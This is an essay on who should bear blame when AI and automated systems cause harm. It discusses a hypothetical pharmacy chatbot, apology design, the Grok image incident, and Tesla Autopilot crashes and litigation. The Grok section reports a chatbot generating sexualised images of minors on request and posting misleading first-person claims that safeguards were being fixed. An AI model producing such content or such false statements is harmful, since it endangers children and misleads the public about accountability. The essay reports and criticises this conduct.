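The philosopher Trystan Goetze rejects the idea of blaming an AI system. Goetze wrote in 2022 that such a system has "no sensitivity to moral reasoning" and that blaming it is "merely shouting into the void" (quoted in Ungless, Horne and Ross, *Till I can get my satisfaction*, 2025). On this view, blaming someone means holding them to a demand they could have met, and something that can't recognise a moral reason could never have met it.

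The comparison with dead slaveholders doesn't fully answer this. A slaveholder can't hear the criticism now, but he could have recognised the wrong when he committed it, and people blame him for not acting on that. The self-driving car was never able to recognise a wrong. A modern chatbot is a harder case because it can discuss moral reasons fluently and change its next answer in response to criticism. The dispute is over whether this amounts to sensitivity to moral reasons or only reproduces the way sensitive people write.

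The pedestrian can also protest, and others can show solidarity with her, just as well by condemning the company that sold the car as by condemning the car itself. The company either chose to sell a car that puts speed before safety or failed to notice that it did, and it can recall the cars.

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a system could let a designer or company off too easily. They reply that the reason to blame the system may be outweighed in that case, and that in a responsibility gap there is no culprit to let off. They add that people may sometimes need to show solidarity with a victim on the spot, when the machine is available and the culprit isn't. A bystander at a crash might be in that position, but the pharmacy's customer isn't, as long as the screen gives her a number to call.

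The argument shows that a customer who shouts at Rosie isn't doing Rosie an injustice and may even be doing something useful. It doesn't follow that the pharmacy may design Rosie to attract the shouting, since the pharmacy gains if the customer blames Rosie and looks no further. But because blame serves to change behaviour, complaints typed into the chat should reach somebody who can fix the system. The pharmacy can arrange that without having Rosie apologise.

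### The satisfaction gap

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes an AI system, or a human in its place, but leaves the public and the people the system harmed dissatisfied. Their argument hardly depends on whether the system is really culpable, because people's wish to punish depends on how the system seems to them.

The best evidence for such a wish comes from surveys by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, including *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). According to a summary by Ungless and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But most were unwilling to give the systems assets or independence, which Lima and colleagues considered preconditions for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deter the system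 from repeating the mistake. At most, they thought it might reform the system, as retraining would.

An older experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra (2004) suggests that people may act on the wish even when they know it is pointless. A computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Some gave up part of their own reward to reduce the program's, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. The stakes were small, and it is hard to know how far the result applies to someone recovering from an overdose.

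The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) that victims can't simply decide to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, this is the strongest reason to let a system accept blame, because the system would offer the customer something that no letter from the pharmacy could. But her claim is about psychology, and Ungless and colleagues treat it as something for researchers to test. They also ask whether human-like design might be used to "deliberately direct blame" and change what punishment people expect, but they leave the question open and do not recommend the practice. Elsewhere they note the risk of agency laundering.

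They answer Goetze's remark about the void by saying that emotional relief matters to victims. Condemning a system in public also announces a standard, which may deter developers even if it can't deter the system. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, two legal scholars whose work they discuss, warn that if the state punished AI systems, people would come to think of them as more human and more capable than they are. Abbott and Sarch would rather have companies designate a "responsible person" in advance, which is similar to Champagne and Tonkens's proposal.

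The pharmacy could easily abuse the customer's wish for satisfaction. Suppose it tells her that it has dismissed Rosie, and a week later the same model is answering questions under the name Daisy. The customer may feel better, but only because she believes something false. If the pharmacy truthfully tells her that it has stopped the chatbot from answering questions about doses, she has a better reason to feel satisfied.

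### Apologies as a design choice

Short of punishment, a system usually accepts blame by apologising. In a full apology, the speaker admits that something went wrong, says who did it, expresses regret and offers to put things right. Rosie can truthfully admit that the dose was wrong and that the program produced it. It can offer compensation only if the pharmacy has authorised this, and it is doubtful whether it can regret anything.

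Designers have good commercial reasons to make systems apologise. For *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), Amama Mahmood and colleagues ran an online study in which 37 people interacted with AI agents that made mistakes. Participants rated agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible?* that people also preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or team they were working with.

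Excuses can also restore trust, depending on what the system looks like. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song (2021) tested apologies from an agent that had given bad investment advice. A human-like agent regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent regained more when it blamed outside causes. A pharmacy that wanted to regain trust would therefore give Rosie a human-like face and have it say "I made a mistake".

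These experiments measured liking and trust, so they don't show whom participants would have held accountable. A customer may like Rosie better for apologising and still blame the pharmacy. The results do show that a company could adopt a self-blaming chatbot purely to keep customers, without considering whom they would blame.

Rosie's name also matters because it is feminine. Stedtler and Leventi discuss an experiment in which male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants to have feminine rather than masculine voices. The men also interrupted the assistants more often than the women did. Stedtler and Leventi warn that such habits may carry over to how people treat women, and that if feminine machines keep apologising, people may expect women to do the same.

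### What developers tell their models to say

An apology like Rosie's may come from the operator's script, but the developer has usually trained the model in how to talk about itself and its errors. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing the behaviour they want from their models.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. It describes Claude in words usually kept for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because it thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Wasserziehr and Brookings to describe AI in mechanical terms.

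Anthropic also lets operators give Claude another name and personality, within limits. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. But an operator may keep private which company's model it is using. So if Rosie, the pharmacy's chatbot, ran on Claude, it could accept blame for the mistake and admit to being an AI while leaving the customer unaware that Anthropic was involved.

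OpenAI replaced its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. The new version, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, adds that models should make errors and risks visible, and that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". OpenAI had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

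The previous year's rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), covered almost exactly the pharmacy's problem. They gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which the model understands the task but gets it wrong. The remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. One such case would be a wrong dose caused partly by the model and partly by a pharmacy that had ignored a warning.

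Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described. A model may also lack the information it needs to admit fault truthfully. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes a lawsuit in which publishers accused Google of training its Gemini model on their books. Their complaint quoted Gemini's confirmation that a novel by N. K. Jemisin was in its training data. On the usual account of how language models work, Gemini can't look up what it was trained on, so its confirmation is poor evidence. The publishers' lawyers replied that they were relying on long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word. Rosie likewise has no way to check whether anyone tested it on doses unless the pharmacy has given it the records.

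### The Grok "apology"

In January 2026, news organisations around the world reported an apology for an image generated by the chatbot Grok, but the apology had not come from any company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok and also ran the social network X, where Grok has its own account and posts public replies. In late December 2025, people were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it was posting the results. On 28 December, at a user's request, it generated an image of two girls in sexualised clothing and estimated their ages at between 12 and 16.

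A few days later, another user asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. Its letter to the "Dear Community" began "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". The letter called the image "a failure in safeguards", said it might have broken US law, and ended by promising that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) also reproduces Grok's reply to a request for "a defiant non-apology". That reply dismissed the complaints: "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the comic *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

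Only the remorseful letter made the news. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected several headlines, including *Newsweek*'s "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". CNBC reported that Grok was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. Reuters, whose stories other outlets reuse, ran a headline beginning "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", which it later changed. Deccan Herald's copy, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of minors in minimal clothing*, quotes another of Grok's posts, in which "we" had identified the lapses and were "urgently fixing them".

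The same Reuters story included the company's actual response to an emailed request for comment, "Legacy Media Lies", which Ball describes as a stock answer that xAI sent to almost any query. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported no response. On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk. Although the article noted that a user had requested the apology, its first sentence described Grok as "admitting" what it had done.

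X's safety team first responded on Saturday 3 January, and it blamed the users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported the team's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The team did not apologize for what Grok could do. The following Tuesday, *Wired* counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had published in under five minutes.

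X restricted image generation to some paying users on 8 January. By then, Grok had generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before Musk began posting about the feature (The New York Times, 2026). Later that month, X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reported that xAI was still answering detailed questions with the same three words.

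This damages the case for letting a system accept blame. Grok accepted it in one post and mocked it in another, depending on what a stranger had typed, so neither post was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought or intended. Reputable newspapers nonetheless reported that a repair was under way. The real news was the company's refusal to answer, but the headlines reported the apology instead. Ball suggests that reporters saw what they expected, a statement in the usual form from an account that looked official. If specialist reporters can make this mistake, a pharmacy's customer probably can too.

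Supporters of letting the system accept blame could reply that Grok is an example of doing so badly. A well-designed system would accept blame only when the company had established the facts, and would refuse to write apologies or insults on request. That would be a real improvement, but everything reliable in such an apology would come from the company, with the system only delivering it. The company could sign the apology itself, which is what people who want to keep blame on companies already favor.

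The case provides less evidence about blame itself, because nobody measured whom readers held responsible. Some readers clearly thought the apology meant little. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* quotes a user who remarked that it is easy for code to apologise when it can't face consequences.

It also doesn't show that xAI designed Grok to take the blame. The Present Age argues that headlines about a contrite chatbot were "exactly what xAI wants". Those headlines may well have been convenient for xAI, but a user had requested the letter, and when X's safety team eventually commented, it blamed users and didn't use Grok's confession. xAI did choose to give Grok a public account that posts in the first person, and to answer reporters with an insult when one sentence would have corrected the story. It is therefore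 responsible for a false impression it could easily have corrected, whether or not it wanted people to have it.

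## The case for making users feel responsible, and what happened with driving automation

When X's safety team finally commented on Grok's images, it warned users that they would face the consequences. That warning was self-serving, but the idea behind it can be defended. Many automated systems are safe only while a person watches them, and someone who expects to be held responsible for the outcome has a reason to watch. Supporters want designers to make users feel responsible before anything goes wrong, with reminders, confirmation buttons, and alarms that sound when users stop paying attention.

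### Why the person watching should expect to answer

People who work with automation tend to accept what the computer recommends and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 participants followed wrong advice from an automated aid, although they had access to information that contradicted it. In a later flight simulator experiment, Skitka's team required some participants to justify their strategies and results. Those participants overlooked fewer problems, followed bad advice less often and performed better overall.

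This is good evidence for the position, but it comes from simulator sessions in which participants knew that someone would question them, and nobody questions drivers after each commute. Cummings herself expected accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies. Her one concrete suggestion for designers was to have as few people as possible share a decision, because people try less hard in a group.

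An interface can also weaken users' sense of responsibility by distancing them psychologically from the harm they do. Cummings calls this distance a "moral buffer." One military planning tool used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, and she thought it could make planning people's deaths feel like a game. She also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. When they could see the person, 70% refused, but only 35% did when the person was out of sight. A screen also keeps the people affected out of sight, and a computer that seems to be in charge gives the user something else to blame. Cummings offers no test of whether the dog changed planners' decisions, so the moral buffer is more a plausible hypothesis than a finding.

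Some recent evidence points the other way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine working in a two-member team that handled bank loans and had discriminated against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI system and at 41 when it was a person. Three further studies found gaps of 9 to 14 points, including when participants judged someone else's responsibility. The best explanation seemed to be that people thought the AI had less freedom to act as it chose. These cases were imagined, and feeling responsible for a loan afterwards differs from checking it beforehand. But the results suggest that people may take on responsibility without the designer encouraging them to, even when they have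 no reason to think they did anything wrong.

Supporters can also appeal to fairness. A lifeguard who reads a novel while a child drowns can't excuse herself by blaming the water, because she took the job knowing what it involved and was able to do it. The driver of a partly automated car is in a similar position if he knew he would have to supervise it and can take over when he needs to. Other people on the road rely on him, though they never agreed to the arrangement. But the argument works only if the driver can do what he agreed to do, and people struggle to stay attentive for long when little is happening. Pools rotate their lifeguards often for this reason.

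### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the human supervising it can take the blame despite having had little control over what it did, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Companies may create one on purpose or by accident.

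One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight, an Airbus's computers override any action by the pilots that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings stop producing enough lift. That night, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the computers handed control to the pilots and no longer protected the plane against stalling.

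One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong way to get out of a stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

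French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the controls, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, and a recovery was possible for much of the fall, but she objects to ending the explanation there. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, which gave them little practice at flying by hand in an emergency. The rules also make it hard to find anyone except the pilot at fault. US law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and under certification standards an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over,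 even if the handover itself is the problem.

Some operators avoid this position. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 overdoses to show how a failure can involve many people. In that case, the technicians could tell that the machine was malfunctioning only from patients' reports of pain, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that a crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a publicised accident, and when the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

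The Uber crash of March 2018 fits the first of these conditions. One of the company's self-driving test cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

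This case is harder for Elish's argument than the Airbus crash. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show, though Uber paid her to watch the road. She probably deserved some blame. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, then removed the feature most likely to catch their lapses. Google had faced the same problem and abandoned cars that need a person to take over when something difficult happens, because it couldn't find a safe way to hand control back.

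A moral buffer and a moral crumple zone are opposite failures, and the same system can produce both. Cummings mentions the US Army's Patriot missiles, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. With so little time, an operator may feel that the computer made the decision, while everyone else can say that the operator could have stopped it. The pharmacy could put its staff in the same position by giving one pharmacist ten seconds to approve each of the chatbot's answers. If a wrong dose got through, the pharmacy could truthfully say that a professional had checked it.

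### Experiments on blaming drivers

Awad and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame the human more than the machine. They described invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly steered into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in.

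In the first study, 786 Americans rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers found no real difference between the two questions and combined them. The preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives these averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Car | Who made a mistake | Blame on human | Blame on machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human is backup | Both | 73 | 57 |
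| Human drives, machine is backup | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, human is backup | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine is backup | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives, second machine is backup | Both | – | 68 (main), 69 (backup) |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human. When both did, they blamed the machine less, but only if it was sharing the car with a person. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, studied humans and machines that acted independently, and in two studies found no difference in how much people blamed them for breaking a norm. So people don't seem to be lenient towards machines in general, but something about sharing control with a human reduces the blame a machine gets when both make mistakes.

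The effect shrank in later studies by Awad and colleagues. The human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, 11 points more in a study that presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles, and under 3 points more when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles. Participants still blamed the human more on average, but a gap of 3 points would rarely change who looks most at fault.

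In those studies the human could have prevented the death. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied cases where the driver's ability to prevent the crash is in doubt. They gave 250 people with driving licences one of five stories each. In all five, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and alerts the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

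Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. But those who rated the driver as less able didn't blame the driver any less. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points lower than the driver's, and the car's was about 65 points lower. It also made no difference whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted off.

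Participants often justified their ratings by saying that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required. That argument is reasonable for the driver reading the news, who, like Hart's captain with his drinking, made a choice that led to the loss of control. It is much weaker for the daydreamer, because supervising a machine that hardly ever fails tends to make minds wander. Beckers and colleagues didn't tell participants about the research on this, and most participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, so better-informed people might judge differently.

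Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of their experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half of them learned that the car also had a manual mode but that its owner had chosen the automatic one. This half condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did, although they still considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner. Stories about robotic surgery, X-rays and investment produced similar results.

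A manufacturer could therefore reduce its share of the blame by fitting a steering wheel. But most of the Americans surveyed by Arnestad and colleagues wanted a manual mode, even if the car would drive better and cost 10% less without one. A manufacturer that fits the wheel may just be giving customers what they want.

How a machine is described may also matter. Longin and colleagues found that people divided responsibility between a human and a warning system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they considered both mere tools.

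### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, concluded in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers mostly used words such as "assist" and "team" for their systems.

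The warnings had the opposite message. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, introducing a new version in 2015. He said it was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and were still responsible. The name and Musk's first remark encourage drivers to relax, and the warning makes it their fault if they do. Tesla may have intended both sincerely, since a company can be proud of a system and still know its limits. But the warning would have worked better if the rest of the design had supported it.

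NHTSA began investigating in 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles attending to other accidents. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) describes 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, which left the driver too little time to do much.

The figure doesn't show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver, though some people took it as proof. A system that detects an obstacle too late will also disengage too late, and in about half of these crashes automatic emergency braking activated. Switching off just before impact wouldn't have helped Tesla's statistics either, because its published safety figures count a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact.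 NHTSA's reporting rules for driver assistance use 30 seconds.

The rest of the report was more damaging to Tesla. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In nine of them, the system gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and in four it gave none at all during that period of use. These drivers seem to have done what the car checked for, which was to keep their hands on the wheel, but what mattered was whether they were watching the road.

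By 2024, the regulator had reviewed 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

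Both sides can use this table. In 59 of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, which is usually enough time to brake, so these drivers did have a chance. But the same numbers show that drivers regularly failed to watch the road, and a manufacturer with access to crash data could see that as well as a regulator could. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a system that drivers could use very freely with weak checks on their attention. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver correct them and kept steering. Autopilot's response can teach drivers not to touch the wheel, which makes them less likely to intervene as the warnings require.

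In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot and accepted that the controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA had already pointed out that driver misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. The crash counts can't show how often drivers stepped in successfully or whether Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving.

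The problem of distraction extends beyond Tesla. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers 2015 to 2025 and finds that distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of partly automated vehicles, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. Some of that difference may reflect what journalists choose to report.

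### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, made up of about $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. In February 2026, as Insurance Journal reported, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and four business groups filed a brief supporting the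 company in July 2026.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left out three features: a limit on the roads where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* adds that their lawyers criticised the name Autopilot. After Bloom's decision, one of the lawyers said that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

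Tesla answers that McGee alone was to blame. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says the three features weren't standard at the time, and that automatic braking for roadside objects might make cars stop for no reason and cause other collisions. It adds that everyone already knows it is dangerous to look for a phone while driving. If manufacturers have to pay for such recklessness, the Chamber argues, they will stop introducing technology that saves lives.

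The point about the accelerator is strong, because it makes this crash look more like ordinary distracted driving than a failed handover. The claim about industry standards is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that had a camera pointed at the driver and worked only on mapped highways, although it was available on only one Cadillac. McGee knew he should watch the road, but Tesla could still have made it easier for him to stop watching. The jury evidently thought that both had failed. The way it split the blame is hard to reconcile with a pure crumple zone, in which the driver would have taken all of it.

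The result might have been very different if McGee had been the one hurt. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and Marquette University Law School notes that in most US states a driver found 67% responsible would have recovered nothing. A driver can therefore bear the whole loss from a crash even when a jury thinks the manufacturer was one-third responsible.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department decided to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence.

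### Moving responsibility along with control

A new name can stop drivers from expecting too much, but they still have to supervise the car. Some manufacturers have instead offered to take responsibility while the system drives. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its future cars was in autonomous mode.

Mercedes-Benz applied a similar idea in Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and could drive in slow motorway traffic while the person at the wheel watched a film. Mercedes said it would take responsibility if the system failed while driving. The person had about ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, and could still be at fault for ignoring it. Drive Pilot worked only on certain roads and at limited speeds, which is roughly the kind of restriction that the plaintiffs in Benavides said Autopilot lacked.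 A company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to build in such restrictions, but they also make the product less attractive, and Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026.

Britain has put a similar division of responsibility into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits where they could take control of a car that is driving itself. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation has to answer to the regulator. A 2018 law already makes the car's insurer compensate the victims of a crash while the car is driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

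Users remain responsible for matters such as insurance and parking, and they lose their immunity if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in time. But the Act requires that the user be able to notice the request and have enough time to respond, and that the car deal safely with a user who doesn't respond at all. A one-second handover could not meet those conditions. The Act therefore applies the fairness argument for making users responsible, but requires the car to be designed so that they can do what they are responsible for.

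The Act also restricts marketing. The government can reserve certain words for authorised self-driving vehicles, and a company commits an offence if its advertising is likely to confuse people about whether a car can safely drive itself without supervision.

Most of this has yet to take effect. Under the government's June 2025 timetable, companies could begin small trials of self-driving taxis and buses in spring 2026, and the full Act would follow in the second half of 2027. Even then, the immunity will not cover people who drive Level 2 cars. They will remain responsible for everything the car does, and the marketing rules will be the main part of the Act that helps them.

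## The case against steering blame, and the test of accuracy

Some people want design to keep blame on companies, some would let the system accept it, and some want users to feel responsible. All of them would let designers steer blame. Opponents of steering think designers shouldn't steer blame at all. In their view, when a customer works out who was at fault for her double dose, she is making a moral judgment that is hers to make, much as her vote is hers to cast. The pharmacy may offer her evidence, as anyone may, but it shouldn't try to lead her to a particular verdict.

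The pharmacy is also an interested party. After a wrong dose, the company that may be at fault writes the page the customer reads, though a court would not let a defendant decide what the jury hears. The company can test two versions on thousands of customers and keep the one that brings fewer complaints, while each customer sees one version and doesn't know there was another. X and Tesla have both assigned blame in ways that favor themselves. X blamed the people who prompted Grok, and Tesla blames the driver in the Benavides case.

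These arguments don't show which influences are wrong. Friends often change each other's minds about blame, and a customer whose sister says "that pharmacy should have checked" has lost nothing. Opponents of steering need to explain how manipulation differs from this kind of influence.

### Two accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuading someone means offering reasons or incentives they can see and weigh. Coercing someone means removing every acceptable option but one, with their knowledge. Manipulating someone means getting around their conscious judgment, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a cognitive bias, a strong emotion or a lack of information. Manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, but influence only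 has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

Customers can plainly see Rosie's face, but its influence is still hidden if they are wrong about why the pharmacy uses it. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Few smokers know the psychology behind the pictures, but everyone can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the same pictures would be manipulative, because people's usually reliable assumptions about their purpose would be wrong. Customers who see Rosie assume that the pharmacy wants to seem friendly, and they are similarly mistaken if it actually keeps Rosie because the persona draws resentment away from management.

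Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) focuses on what manipulation does to the victim. It describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator adjusts to move someone away from the ideal for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that a belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when someone dwells on a thing that matters less to the choice at hand. Rosie's apology could have all three effects, leading the customer to believe that the program feels remorse, feel sorry for it, and think about the arithmetic instead of the decision to skip the tests.

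The two accounts lead to different conclusions about some designs. Suppose the chatbot says openly, "Please don't complain, or my team will be in trouble." Susser and colleagues don't count open guilt trips as manipulation, because the target knows what is happening and can resist it. On Noggle's account, the plea is manipulative if the customer has nothing to feel guilty about. Now suppose the pharmacy truthfully tells customers that another company built the model, but only because its tests show that this halves complaints. The customer's new belief is true and relevant, so Noggle's account gives little reason to object, while Susser and colleagues could object to the concealed purpose.

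Each account also has trouble with ordinary cases. Most people would call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, yet both are easy to notice, which counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. They also need not involve a false belief or a misplaced emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle responded in 2025 with a broader theory, on which manipulation works by causing mistakes. These mistakes include adopting a false belief and giving in to pressure against one's own better judgment.

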